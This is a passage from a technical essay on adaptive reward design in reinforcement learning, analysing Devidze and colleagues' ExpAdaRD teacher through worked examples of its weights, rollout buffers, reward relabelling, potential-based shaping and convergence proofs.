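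For any fixed learner, the longer-horizon score is linear in the reward, so the teacher still solves a linear program. But computing the score's weights requires predicting where the learner will go over the next $h$ steps, which Devidze and colleagues give as one reason for choosing $h = 1$. They also argue that a low $h$ leads to stronger reward signals and faster learning, because the teacher then has to reward a good action immediately. For a teacher with several types of learner, they suggest summing the criterion over different horizons.

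The one-step version suits ExpAdaRD because its regions cover the whole grid and let the teacher attach a reward to any action anywhere. It would work poorly for ExpRD's sparse rewards. If a teacher can reward only two doorways, much of the value of those rewards comes from drawing the learner towards the doorways from other cells, which a one-step score doesn't count.

### Why the best action can get the smallest weight

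The formula behaves in ways that are easier to see with some invented numbers. Suppose the task has one state, the run ends after one action, and the target policy takes the best action. To see how the teacher will set the reward for an action $a$, collect the terms that contain $R(a)$. Their total weight is

$$w(a) = \pi(a)\Big(\pi(a)\big[A(a) - \bar A\big] - \sum_b \pi(b)^2\big[A(b) - \bar A\big]\Big),$$

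where $\bar A$ is the learner's average advantage. The sum is there because raising one action's reward also raises the average against which the formula compares every action.

With four actions, the weights might look like this:

| Action | Advantage | Probability | Advantage minus learner's average | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.038 |
| Second | −1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.084 |
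| Third | −2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.078 |
| Worst | −4 | 0.4 | −1.6 | −0.200 |

The best action has the smallest positive weight because the learner seldom tries it. The third action is only slightly better than the learner's average but gets about twice the weight because the learner takes it three times as often.

If a cap of 10 is the only constraint, the teacher sets each action's reward using only the sign of its weight. The first three actions all get +10 and the worst gets −10. This reward steers the learner away from the worst action but doesn't distinguish among the other three.

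The size of a region matters in ExpAdaRD because the weights of all the cells that share a value add up. If an action is best in a cell where the learner seldom takes it, but bad in another cell of the same region where the learner takes it constantly, the second cell will probably outweigh the first.

The invariance constraint improves the unshared example. When a run lasts one action, the constraint requires $R(a) \le R(\text{best}) + A(a)$, so the second action must earn at least 1 less than the best, the third at least 2 less and the worst at least 4 less. The teacher's best choice of rewards is then 10, 9, 8 and −10, which ranks the actions correctly.

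### When the best action gets a negative weight

The best action can get a negative weight if the learner takes it rarely enough. Suppose three actions have advantages of 0, −1 and −4, and the learner takes them with probabilities 0.01, 0.59 and 0.40. The learner's average advantage is −2.19, so the best action is 2.19 above average. The formula multiplies this by the squared probability, which leaves almost nothing, and then subtracts a larger sum. The three weights are about −0.001, 0.341 and −0.340.

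A teacher constrained only by the cap would therefore set the rewards to −10, 10 and −10. The best action would get the same punishment as the worst, and a learner that trained on these rewards for long enough would settle on the middling action.

The invariance constraint prevents this. The middling action must now earn at least 1 less than the best, so the teacher can raise its reward only by raising the best action's reward too. Each unit of increase gains 0.341 from the middling action and loses 0.001 on the best one. The teacher therefore chooses rewards of 10, 9 and −10, giving the best action the highest reward despite its negative weight.

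The negative weight is correct. In a task of this kind, $w(a)$ is also the rate at which the probability of action $a$ would change if the learner trained on the original advantages, so this learner would at first take the best action less often, even when training on the true reward. It tries the middling action 59 times as often as the best one, so its preference for the middling action grows much faster.

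*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect in a simplified model of language-model training, where a softmax policy picks a single output. It proves that if the best output is rare enough compared with a mediocre one, the policy first concentrates on the mediocre output and can stay there arbitrarily long. Giving the mediocre output the lowest possible reward avoids the delay. The proof assumes exact gradients and outputs that share no features, but a simulation with sampled gradients showed a similar trend.

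They also found the effect in a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained to follow two instructions at once. One such instruction was to start the response with a verb. When the model initially satisfied one instruction far more often than the other, giving half the reward for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only fully correct responses could teach it both. In some of these cases, however, the model learned both instructions quickly from partial rewards and failed with the stricter reward.

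Their remedy exposes a weakness in the one-step criterion. In the three-action example, it would mean rewards of 10, −10 and −10, which the invariance constraint allows. Of the rewards below, it is the only one that makes the learner take the best action more often after the next small update, yet it has the lowest score:

| Rewards for best, middling and worst action | Allowed by the invariance constraint? | One-step score | Probability of best action after a small update |
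|---|---|---|---|
| −10, 10, −10 | No | 6.81 | Falls |
| 10, 9, −10 | Yes | 6.45 | Falls |
| 0, −1, −4 (original) | Yes | 1.02 | Falls |
| 10, −10, −10 | Yes | −0.02 | Rises |

The scores are correct under the criterion, which measures improvement over a single update. Moving the learner from the worst action to the middling one improves it most in one update, and punishing both actions equally moves it slightly in the opposite direction. But the best single update can be a poor start to a long course of training.

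Revising the reward corrects this eventually. Once the worst action is less than about 0.43 times as likely as the best, the middling action's weight turns negative and the teacher cuts its reward from 9 to −10. But if the updates are small and the teacher revises after each one, the probability of the best action has by then dropped from 0.01 to about 0.0003. Even though the teacher always chooses the reward that gives the best next step, the learner needs roughly 80 times as much training to take the best action half the time as it would with fixed rewards of 10 for the best action and −10 for the other two.

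How much this matters depends on the learner. A learner that takes the action with the highest reward would switch to the best action as soon as it saw the rewards 10, 9 and −10. *Natural* policy gradient, a variant that rescales each step to suit the policy, removes the extra factor of $\pi$ from the inner sum. The weights in the example would then be 0.022, 0.702 and −0.724, so the best action's weight would have the right sign. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that natural policy gradient solves this slow learning in theory but is impractical for large language models, because it requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter.

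### What the learner never tries

An action in a given state has zero weight if the learner never takes it there, or if either the learner or the target policy never reaches that state. The score doesn't depend on the rewards for such actions, so the solver can set those rewards to any values that the constraints allow.

A softmax policy never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so very rare actions get very small weights instead of zero weights, and the signs of those weights can be wrong. For a very rare action, the first term in the bracket of $w(a)$ is almost zero, and the rest depends only on how good and how common the *other* actions are. In the three-action example, an action with a probability of one in a million would get a negative weight however good or bad it was.

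This mostly reflects a limit of the learner rather than a flaw in the criterion. Shang and colleagues proved that if two rewards differ only on outputs that are rare enough at the start, softmax policies trained on them for a given time stay almost identical. The proof assumes exact gradients, which include every output, so the result doesn't depend on the learner failing to sample the rare ones. It holds because each output's effect on the update is multiplied by its own probability, so even a huge reward for something the learner almost never does has little effect on the next step.

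ExpAdaRD's teacher therefore can't be relied on to make a learner explore. It can reinforce good behavior that the learner already shows occasionally, but the learner must first try that behavior through its own randomness. Russo raises the same concern about learners that imitate their own successes. Each exact update improves the policy, but nothing forces the learner to explore, so progress could stall if the policy settles too early on a few actions.

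Sharing reward values within a region partly solves this problem, because cells the learner hasn't reached get the same rewards as those it has visited. This helps if the same moves are good in both. If the learner hasn't visited any part of a region, the criterion provides no guidance there until the learner enters it.

### What changes without the learner's policy

ExpRD has no such blind spot because its score ignores what the learner does. Devidze and colleagues based it on the gap between the target policy's action and each alternative, as measured by the designed reward over $h$ steps:

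$$\delta_h(s,a) = Q_h\big(s,\pi^T(s)\big) - Q_h(s,a).$$

For each suboptimal action, they compare this gap with $\delta^*(s,a)$, the full long-term gap in the original task, and subtract any shortfall:

$$I_{\text{ExpRD}}(R) = -\sum_{h}\sum_{s}\sum_{a}\max\big(0,\ \delta^*(s,a) - \delta_h(s,a)\big).$$

In the experiments, $h$ took the values 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32. A perfect score is 0, meaning the reward reflects the full loss from every mistake at all of these horizons. All states and suboptimal actions count equally, even those the learner never encounters.

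In the three-action example, the original gaps are 1 and 4. ExpRD's score for the harmful reward of −10, 10 and −10 is −25 at each horizon, which clearly rules it out even without an invariance constraint. The other three rewards in the table all get 0, the best possible score, so the criterion doesn't distinguish the reward that starts moving this learner towards the best action from the two that at first move it away.

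A score that ignores the policy can't pick the best reward for every learner, because the best reward differs between learners. Razin and colleagues proved this for language models that learn from a *reward model*, a program that scores their outputs. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the current policy is likely to produce, learning is slow, no matter how accurately the reward model ranks outputs. They also constructed two reward models and two families of starting policies such that each reward model trains a different family quickly and the other arbitrarily slowly.

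Experiments agreed with the theory. A language model with 2.8 billion parameters improved more slowly with a reward model that ranked every pair of outputs correctly but gave them similar scores than with less accurate reward models. In a separate test of four public reward models, the best choice depended on which language model was being trained.

A score that takes the policy into account can still predict training results poorly. Shang and colleagues adjusted the usual accuracy measure for reward models so that it ignored errors unlikely to harm the current policy. The adjusted measure usually predicted the results of training better, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Weighting the examples by how likely the model was to produce each output, an idea close to ExpAdaRD's squared probability, did not consistently help. Those measures had to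 predict an entire training run from the starting policy, whereas ExpAdaRD's teacher computes a new score at every revision, so each score only has to hold until the next revision.

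## Scheduling the updates and keeping a buffer of recent rollouts

In the simplest form of ExpAdaRD, the teacher and the learner alternate, with one new reward for every policy update. In their experiments, Devidze and colleagues put the two on separate schedules and added a buffer of recent rollouts for the learner to train on. A *rollout* is one recorded run of the policy in the environment, lasting at most 30 steps in their tasks.

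### The full algorithm

Besides the inputs of the basic loop, the full algorithm takes three numbers: the *reward interval* $N_r$, the *policy interval* $N_\pi$ and the buffer size $D_{\max}$. It starts from the learner's initial policy $\pi_0$, and in each round $k$ it goes through four steps:

1. If $k$ is a multiple of $N_r$, the teacher finds the allowed reward with the highest informativeness score against $\pi_{k-1}$, and this becomes $R_k$. Otherwise $R_k = R_{k-1}$.
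2. If $k$ is a multiple of $N_\pi$, the learner uses its training algorithm $L$ to compute $\pi_k = L(\pi_{k-1}, R_k)$ from the latest rollouts in the buffer. Otherwise $\pi_k = \pi_{k-1}$.
3. The learner runs $\pi_k$ once in the environment and records the states and actions, $(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_H)$.
4. The new rollout goes into the buffer. If the buffer is full, the oldest rollout drops out.

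The paper calls $N_r$ and $N_\pi$ update "rates", but they are intervals, so doubling one of them halves the number of updates. The main experiments used $N_\pi = 2$ and $N_r = 5$. With a buffer that holds at least nine rollouts, the first ten rounds go like this:

| Round | Reward | Policy update | Policy that makes the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $R_0$ | None | $\pi_0$ |
| 2 | $R_0$ | From rollout 1 | $\pi_2$ |
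| 3 | $R_0$ | None | $\pi_2$ |
| 4 | $R_0$ | From rollouts 1–3 | $\pi_4$ |
| 5 | New reward $R_5$, scored against $\pi_4$ | None | $\pi_4$ |
| 6 | $R_5$ | From rollouts 1–5 | $\pi_6$ |
| 7 | $R_5$ | None | $\pi_6$ |
| 8 | $R_5$ | From rollouts 1–7 | $\pi_8$ |
| 9 | $R_5$ | None | $\pi_8$ |
| 10 | New reward $R_{10}$, scored against $\pi_8$ | From rollouts 1–9 | $\pi_{10}$ |

In round 10 both updates are due, and the teacher updates the reward first. The learner then makes its fifth policy update under a reward just fitted to its current policy. If the learner updated its policy first, it would use $R_5$, which the teacher fitted to the policy from two updates earlier.

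The same holds after every revision. The policy does not change between rounds 5 and 6, so the update in round 6 also starts from the policy that the teacher scored. Later updates under the same reward start from a policy that has since changed. The informativeness criterion estimates the effect of a single update, so strictly speaking it applies only to the first update after each revision.

The updates in rounds 2 and 4 need an initial reward $R_0$, but the listing never defines it, and neither does the copy in Devidze's thesis. The original reward would be a natural choice because the constraints always allow it, but a learner that had not yet reached the goal would then receive only zeros, and its first two updates would change nothing. The teacher could avoid this by solving the design problem once before round 1. The paper also gives no value for $D_{\max}$, so anyone repeating the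 experiments must take $R_0$ and $D_{\max}$ from the published code or choose them.

### How many rewards the teacher designs

Devidze and colleagues show designed rewards up to round 200,000. By then, a learner with $N_\pi = 2$ has updated its policy 100,000 times. The teacher's workload depends on the reward interval, for which they also tried 100 and 1,000:

| Reward interval | Reward optimisations in 200,000 rounds | Policy updates per designed reward | Policy updates before the first revision |
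|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40,000 | 2.5 on average | 2 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 50 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 500 | 499 |

With an interval of 5, the learner alternates between two and three updates per reward, because 5 is not a multiple of 2.

If each optimisation took a tenth of a second, 40,000 of them would take a little over an hour for one learner, and about 44 hours for the 40 runs of the four-rooms experiment. At an interval of 1,000, each learner would need only 200 optimisations, which would take 20 seconds. A person could conceivably write 200 rewards but not 40,000. The longer intervals also reduced the variance of the results without affecting overall performance, so the frequent revisions may not have been worth the extra time.

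There is no reason to make the reward interval shorter than the policy interval. The teacher's problem changes only when the learner's policy does, so with $N_r = 1$ and $N_\pi = 2$ the teacher would solve every problem twice and could get the same answer both times.

### Where the alternation comes from

The practice of alternating between reward and policy updates comes from work on learners that design their own rewards. Devidze and colleagues cite four examples:

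- Sorg, Singh and Lewis's *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010)
- Zheng, Oh and Singh's *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018)
- SORS, a self-supervised method by Memarian, Goo and colleagues (2021)
- ExploRS (2022), their own earlier framework

In all four methods, the learner repeatedly adjusts the parameters of a reward and then improves its policy using the adjusted reward. Devidze and colleagues cite the three later methods as precedents for updating the policy more often than the reward. They chose similar intervals and give stability as their reason.

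A learner without a teacher has another reason to wait between revisions. It can judge a reward only by training on it, so it needs fresh rollouts to tell whether the last change helped. According to Bahrpeyma, Sorg and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both adjust the reward based on measured task performance. ExpAdaRD's teacher, however, already knows how good every action is, so it can calculate the next reward from the learner's policy without any rollouts, and only the learner needs the buffer.

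The methods also differ in how much each update changes the reward. The 2010 method takes small gradient ascent steps, so consecutive rewards are similar. ExpAdaRD's teacher solves the whole design problem again at each update, and a slight change in the policy can produce a very different reward. An interval that works for small adjustments may therefore not suit ExpAdaRD, and the experiments with intervals of 100 and 1,000 support its schedule better than the precedents do.

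### How large the buffer should be

For each rollout, the REINFORCE learner in the experiments computes

$$\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, G_t,$$

where $G_t$ is the discounted designed reward from step $t$ to the end of the run. It averages this over the rollouts and moves the preferences $\theta$ in that direction. In effect, actions become more likely if large rewards followed them.

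An average over one or two rollouts is very noisy. Suppose each rollout visits a particular state once, and the learner takes the best action there with probability 0.1. Two rollouts have a 19 per cent chance of including that action, while twenty have an 88 per cent chance. In general, averaging over ten times as many independent rollouts cuts the random error by a factor of about three.

But REINFORCE assumes that the rollouts come from the current policy. With one rollout per round and a policy update every two rounds, only the newest two rollouts come from that policy (at the first update, there is only one rollout). A buffer of two would therefore satisfy the assumption. In a buffer of twenty, the rollouts come from ten versions of the policy, and the oldest version is nine updates out of date.

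Old rollouts can do more than slow the learner down. Suppose that a run consists of a single choice between two actions, with designed rewards of 1 and 0.5. The learner now takes the better action with probability 0.8. Under the softmax rule, each sample of the better action raises the preference for it by $(1 - 0.8) \times 1 = 0.2$, and each sample of the worse action lowers it by $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$, both multiplied by the step size. On fresh rollouts, the average change is

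$$0.8(0.2) - 0.2(0.4) = +0.08.$$

Now suppose all the rollouts date from a time when the learner took the better action with probability 0.2. The average becomes

$$0.2(0.2) - 0.8(0.4) = -0.28,$$

so the learner moves away from the better action, even though every reward in the calculation is correct. The worse action also earns a positive reward, and on fresh rollouts the effects of a reward common to both actions cancel out. On old rollouts they do not. ExpAdaRD's teacher has no reason to avoid such rewards, because a common reward does not affect the informativeness score.

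There are two standard remedies. The learner can subtract its current average reward, 0.9 here, from every reward before the calculation. The change on old rollouts is then +0.26, which has the right sign but is more than three times the correct value of +0.08. Or the learner can multiply each sample by the ratio of the action's current probability to its old one, which is 4 for the better action and 0.25 for the worse. This gives the correct value. In longer runs, though, correcting for the whole run means multiplying the ratios of all its steps, and 30 steps with a ratio of only 1.1 give a weight of about 17. A few rollouts then dominate the average, which brings back the noise that the large buffer was meant to remove. ExpAdaRD's listing includes neither remedy, although the training algorithm $L$ could contain one.

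The right buffer size depends on how far the policy has moved since the oldest rollout in the buffer. A learner that takes small steps can use a buffer of fifty rollouts with little harm, but even ten may be too many just after the reward has changed sharply, because the policy may then change a lot in a few updates. A fixed $D_{\max}$ is a compromise between these cases, and the paper reports no experiments that vary it.

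### Scoring old rollouts under the current reward

ExpAdaRD's rollouts contain states and actions but no rewards. The designed reward is a function of the state and the action, so the learner can compute rewards whenever it needs them. In round 10, it can score all nine stored rollouts under $R_{10}$, including the four it made before the teacher had designed any reward. Recomputing the rewards of stored experience is usually called *relabelling*, and here it needs no separate step because there are no stored rewards to replace.

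This also ensures that each return sums rewards from only one version of the reward function. The teacher revises the function only between runs, and at each update the learner applies one version to every step of every run.

Relabelling corrects the rewards, but the nine rollouts still contain actions that older policies chose, so the problem in the two-action example remains. Relabelling also requires a learner that can discard its old rewards. A program can do this easily, but a human pupil will still remember being praised for a move after the teacher changes the scoring.

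### Learners that reuse old data

REINFORCE can work with a short buffer. *Off-policy* learners, such as Q-learning with a replay buffer, reuse data from old policies, often hundreds of thousands of moves. They usually store each move as a state, an action, a reward and a next state, so the stored rewards go out of date when the teacher revises the reward function.

Suppose the teacher has just cut the reward for an action from 9 to −10, and the run ends after that action. If the buffer holds 90 old records of it and 10 new ones, the average stored reward is 7.1. A learner that trains on this buffer will keep treating the action as good until most of the old records have dropped out.

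If the program relabels the buffer as soon as the teacher revises the reward, all 100 records change to −10. But the learner's estimate of the action's value is outside the buffer, so it is still 9. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first relabelled record moves the estimate to −0.5, and after five records it is within 0.6 of −10. In a longer task, the values of earlier states depend on this estimate, so they take longer to adjust.

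PEBBLE (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a method for training a learner interactively from feedback, has two main components, relabelling and unsupervised pre-training. Its reward comes from a model of what people prefer, which changes with every new batch of feedback. RL-VLM-F (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) built on PEBBLE's settings but replaced the human judges with a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input.

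An older technique called hindsight relabelling instead changes the *goal* of a stored run, for instance by treating the place where the learner ended up as the target. The reward changes with the goal, so no teacher needs to revise the reward function.

### Old and new potentials in the same move

Relabelling is simple when the reward depends on one state and one action, as in ExpAdaRD. It is easier to get wrong with potential-based shaping, because the added reward, $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, depends on the potential of two states. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two procedures that are both called recomputing the shaping reward. One recomputes both terms under the current potential. The other recomputes only $\gamma\Phi(s')$ and keeps the originally recorded value of $\Phi(s)$.

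The difference is large even on the three-by-three grid. Take the potential of 5 minus the distance to the goal, with 0 at the goal itself, and suppose the teacher then doubles it everywhere. The potential of a cell next to the goal rises from 4 to 8. From that cell, a learner can step into the goal for the original reward of 10, or push against the outer wall forever and stay where it is. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted totals are:

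| Relabelling | Step into the goal | Push against the wall forever |
|---|---|---|
| Both terms under the new potential | $10 - 8 = 2$ | $(7.2 - 8)/0.1 = -8$ |
| New arrival term, old departure term | $10 - 4 = 6$ | $(7.2 - 4)/0.1 = 32$ |

When both terms are new, stepping into the goal is better by 10, as in the original task. The learner does best with mixed terms by standing next to the goal and never entering it. The same fault kept the simulated cyclist riding in circles, but here both versions of the potential are sound and only the relabelling is wrong.

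Recomputing both terms is safe in a more limited sense. Between revisions the potential is fixed, so the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) applies, and the best policies are those of the original task. Each revision introduces a different fixed potential. Bahrpeyma points out that the learner is therefore working through a series of separate problems, which Devlin and Kudenko's theorem on changing potentials does not cover. ExpAdaRD also produces such a series, since each of its rewards meets the invariance constraint on its own.

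Bahrpeyma compares relabelling with three other ways to handle stored moves, and each gives something up:

| Method | What it preserves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Store both potentials as they were at the time of the move | The changing-potential guarantee and a true record of past rewards | A steady target, because each training batch mixes many versions |
| Recompute both terms under the current potential | The fixed-potential guarantee for the current version | The record of past rewards, and a steady target across revisions |
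| Revise only at set times and empty the buffer each time | Approximately all of these until the next revision | Most of the stored data |
| Limit how fast the potential can change | An approximation with a known error | Large revisions |

In round 10, ExpAdaRD updates the policy straight after revising the reward. If it emptied the buffer at the revision, the learner would have no rollouts to learn from.

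Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of which of these losses matters most in practice. Learners that use only fresh rollouts don't face this choice, but their target still changes whenever the reward does.

### Relabelling in practice: potentials from a vision-language model

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, relabel a large buffer many times during training. Their learner controls a simulated robot arm that has to open a window, press a button or do some similar task, and it gets a reward of 1 per step once the object is in its goal position. Every 4,000 steps, a vision-language model looks at 20 pairs of images from earlier in training and judges which image in each pair is closer to the goal. A smaller neural network learns to assign each image a score $r$ that agrees with these judgements, and the potential is

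$$\Phi(s) = 0.9\,\sigma(r(s)),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The potential of a terminal state is 0. The factor of 0.9 keeps the potential below the goal reward, so that reaching the goal still pays. After each round of judgements, the program retrains the network and recomputes the shaping rewards in the buffer.

A training run lasts a million steps, which allows almost 250 revisions. Each episode lasts 280 or 500 steps, so a revision comes about every 14 or 8 episodes respectively, which is close to ExpAdaRD's shortest schedule. (This paper also uses the symbols $N_r$ and $N_\pi$, but for the number of training steps per update, not the number of rounds between updates.) The buffer holds 200,000 steps, so without relabelling, a full buffer would contain rewards from about 50 versions of the potential.

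Müller and Kudenko cite Devlin and Kudenko's theorem as their guarantee that the best policies stay the same. Bahrpeyma does not fully accept this, because the theorem fails if the program refreshes only the arrival terms, and if it refreshes both kinds of term, the theorem for fixed potentials applies instead. Bahrpeyma thinks the published description does not make clear which the program does.

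The listing supports the safer reading. Its formula for the shaping reward contains a single potential with no version number, and its update step recomputes the shaping rewards with the updated network, with no mention of keeping any earlier term. Actions taken after a revision also get their rewards from the updated network. If this reading is right, all rewards in the buffer always come from the same potential, and no version of it changes which policies are optimal. In that case the paper's guarantee is sound, but the paper cites the wrong theorem for it.

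The results fit this reading. In one experiment, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model with a program whose error rate they could set, and trained 20 learners at each setting on a door-opening task. Even when every judgement was wrong, so that the potential favoured states further from the goal, the learners still learned to perform well on the original reward. Mixed potentials could have prevented this. The error they add to a move is $\gamma$ times the change in the arrival state's potential since the move was stored. That error could reach almost 0.9 here, nearly as much as the reward for a step at the goal. But it would be small if the potential had settled early, so the experiment does not rule out mixing.

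A comparison with RL-VLM-F shows the value of using the judgements only as a potential. Müller and Kudenko gave RL-VLM-F the original reward as well, and it used the same kind of judgements but added the network's score directly to the reward. It did about as well as the potential-based method on the window and microwave tasks, but it interfered with learning a good policy on the button, burner and light-switch tasks. The judgements were often poor, with accuracy ranging from 48 to 75 per cent over seven tasks, where always choosing the same position in the pair would have scored 49.5 per cent. On the two tasks where accuracy was no better than that, the potential-based method still learned slightly faster than a learner with only the original reward.

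These experiments don't show how much of the improvement depended on relabelling, because no learner trained with the same changing potential and an unrelabelled buffer. The learners with fixed rewards also had a larger buffer, which kept a million moves, enough for all of training, while those with changing rewards kept only the latest 200,000. Müller and Kudenko do not explain the difference, but memory may be one reason, because relabelling requires an image for every stored move. At 300 by 300 pixels, 200,000 uncompressed colour images take up about 54 gigabytes, and a million would take up 270. Buffer size does not affect the comparison with RL-VLM-F, because both methods used the smaller buffer. Müller and Kudenko warn that frequent changes to the reward may hinder convergence even with relabelling, and they suggest designing learners to handle a changing reward.

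## Convergence: speed, stability and how often to revise

Devidze and colleagues prove one theorem about how quickly a learner improves when a teacher revises the learner's reward function. The theorem covers a simpler teacher and learner than those in their experiments, and it does not account for any harm that frequent revision might do.

### A fast result for a learner that ignores the future

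Theorem 1 of the paper makes four assumptions:

- The task has finitely many states and actions, and the target policy is optimal for the original reward.
- The teacher can set a separate reward for every action in every state. The only limit is a cap on size, $|R(s,a)| \le R_{\max}$, with no regions and no invariance constraint.
- In every round, the teacher picks the reward with the highest one-step informativeness score.
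- The learner considers only the immediate reward. In each state it takes the action with the highest designed reward, $\pi_k(s) = \arg\max_a R_k(s,a)$, and chooses at random between ties.

Under these assumptions, the learner's policy converges in $O(|\mathcal{A}|)$ rounds, at most proportional to the number of actions. In each state, the final policy takes the action with the highest advantage over the target policy. The bound does not depend on the number of states because the teacher and the learner handle all states at once.

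The proof works by elimination. With only a cap to respect, the teacher can treat each state separately, giving an action $+R_{\max}$ if its weight in the score is positive and $-R_{\max}$ if it is negative. The learner starts by taking all actions equally often. When a learner divides its choices evenly among $m$ actions, the weight of each one reduces to

$$w(a) = \frac{A(a) - \bar A}{m^2},$$

where $\bar A$ is the average advantage of those $m$ actions. Actions below the average therefore get the lowest reward, and the learner drops them. It then divides its choices evenly among the survivors. Their average is higher, so some of them now fall below it. The worst survivor is always below average unless all the survivors are equally good, so at least one action goes in each round and the process takes at most $|\mathcal{A}| - 1$ rounds.

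Two examples with four actions show how the advantages affect the speed:

| Advantages | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, −1, −2, −4 | Average −1.75; drops −2 and −4 | Average −0.5; drops −1 | Already finished |
| 0, −1, −10, −100 | Average −27.75; drops −100 | Average −3.67; drops −10 | Average −0.5; drops −1 |

In the second example, one terrible action lowers the average so much that a bad action survives the first round. Only extreme cases take the maximum number of rounds. Ten actions take four rounds if their advantages are evenly spaced. They take the maximum of nine only if the worst action's loss is more than 200,000 times that of the second best.

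The same learner would do far worse with the original reward. On the three-by-three grid, only the two moves into the goal earn a reward, so a learner that considers only immediate rewards would move at random in the other six cells forever.

### Gaps in the proof

Devidze and colleagues do not discuss three weaknesses that appear when one works through the proof by hand.

The first concerns actions that the learner has already dropped. Their weight is zero, so their reward doesn't affect the score. The rule printed in the proof gives $+R_{\max}$ to any action for which the bracketed part of the weight is zero or more. That part is exactly zero for a dropped action, so the rule would restore its high reward, but the next step of the proof assumes that the action keeps its penalty.

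The learner's convergence depends on this detail. With the same advantages of 0, −1, −2 and −4, the printed rule makes the learner drop the second action in round 2 but take back the third and fourth. From round 3 onwards, the learner alternates between the actions with advantages 0, −1 and −2 and those with advantages 0, −1 and −4. Even if the learner found the best policy, it would not keep it, because the rule would then give every action $+R_{\max}$. The teacher can fix this by leaving a reward unchanged whenever its weight is zero.

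With that repair, a dropped action never comes back, so the starting policy matters. Theorem 1 does not specify one, but its proof assumes that all actions begin equally likely. As an earlier example showed, a learner that takes the best action only 1 per cent of the time can give that action a negative weight. A teacher limited only by the cap would then penalise the action, and the learner would drop it for good. The invariance constraint prevented this in the example, but Theorem 1 does not include it.

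The last weakness matters most for the case for adaptive design, because the theorem shows that adaptive rewards can beat the original reward, but not that they can beat the best fixed one. A teacher could give $+R_{\max}$ to the target policy's action in every state and $-R_{\max}$ to every other action, and never revise the reward. The cap allows this, and the learner would adopt the target policy in the first round. The adaptive teacher may need several rounds to get the same result.

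The adaptive teacher is slower here because Devidze and colleagues derived its score for a learner that takes small policy-gradient steps, while the learner in the theorem switches immediately to the action with the highest reward.

### When revising the reward can win

In Theorem 1, a fixed reward can be perfect because the teacher can set a separate reward for every action in every state. Revising the reward helps more when it cannot guide the learner in every state at once.

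In an example corridor of ten cells with the exit at the right-hand end, the teacher can attach rewards to only one cell at a time. The learner adjusts its preferences using immediate rewards alone, so a reward of zero leaves them unchanged. Under a fixed reward, it learns to go right in one cell and moves at random in the other nine, but a teacher who moves the reward to a new cell at each revision can teach all ten. This works only because the learner keeps what it learned earlier. The learner in Theorem 1 would go back to random moves in a cell as soon as its rewards there became equal.

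There is less reason to revise the reward when regions are coarse. If two cells in a region need opposite actions, revising their shared reward helps only while the learner spends most of its time in one of them.

The clearest separation between adaptive and non-adaptive rewards comes from research on attacks. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker who tries to force a chosen policy on a Q-learning program by adding an amount between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$ to each reward. A non-adaptive attacker bases this amount only on the current move, while an adaptive attacker also uses the program's table of value estimates. The attacker tries to minimize the number of steps at which the table disagrees with the target policy. They note that the same framework applies to teaching.

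Their running example is a chain of five cells with the goal at the right-hand end. The attacker wants the learner to push against the wall whenever it is in the leftmost cell. Their non-adaptive attack leaves the values in the other cells unchanged, so the learner still prefers to move right in them. It reaches the left end only through random exploration, which can take time exponential in the number of states.

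The adaptive attack first rewards whatever moves lead the learner to the target cell. Once there, it rewards the target action until that action has the highest value in the table. If there are several target cells, it starts with the farthest and works through them one at a time without undoing earlier successes. Zhang and colleagues prove that its cost is at most

$$\frac{|A|}{1-\varepsilon}\left[D_\varepsilon\left(\frac{|A|}{\varepsilon}\right)^{k} + k\,H\,|S|\right].$$

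Here $k$ is the number of target states, $H$ is the maximum length of a run, $\varepsilon$ is the probability of a random exploratory move, and $D_\varepsilon$ is the expected travel time between the two states that are farthest apart. In grid worlds where $H$ is at most proportional to the number of states, this bound is polynomial in the number of states if the cap $\Delta$ is large enough never to restrict the attacker and $k$ grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of states.

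The condition on $k$ seriously limits a teacher. With four actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the ratio $|A|/\varepsilon$ is 40, so the bound contains a factor of 40 for one target state and 64,000 for three. The bound is useless for a teacher who wants the right action in all 49 cells of a four-rooms grid.

The exponential bound on the number of steps for non-adaptive attacks is an upper bound for one particular attack, so it does not prove that every non-adaptive attack is slow. The experiments provide some evidence that non-adaptive attacks are slower. On chains of 3 to 12 states, the number of steps grew roughly exponentially for the best non-adaptive attack that a computer search found, but linearly for the adaptive attacks. With $\Delta = 1$ on the five-cell chain, the adaptive attack took about 30 steps, and a search that started from it reduced this to 13. The search for non-adaptive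 attacks had no such starting point. In a separate test on four tasks, the same search method without a starting point never found an adaptive attack that achieved all the target actions, so it may have missed good non-adaptive attacks too.

Zhang and colleagues found that under a tight cap, $\Delta = 0.1$, the adaptive attacks were no better than the non-adaptive ones. One might have expected adaptation to help most in this case, because a small reward has to go where it is most useful.

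Teaching also lacks the conflict that makes the chain hard, where the attacker has to lure the learner to a place that the task gives it no reason to visit. A teacher usually wants the learner to follow a good route, and rewards for the early steps of that route bring it to the later ones. With a fixed reward based on the optimal values, the learner needed only 15 episodes in the earlier four-rooms test. These results therefore support adaptive teaching mainly when a limit on the reward's form rules out a fixed reward that guides the learner along the whole route.

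### What frequent revision does to the learner

Revising the reward often keeps it closely fitted to the learner's current policy. But if the learner keeps value estimates, each revision also changes the correct values, so the estimates may never converge.

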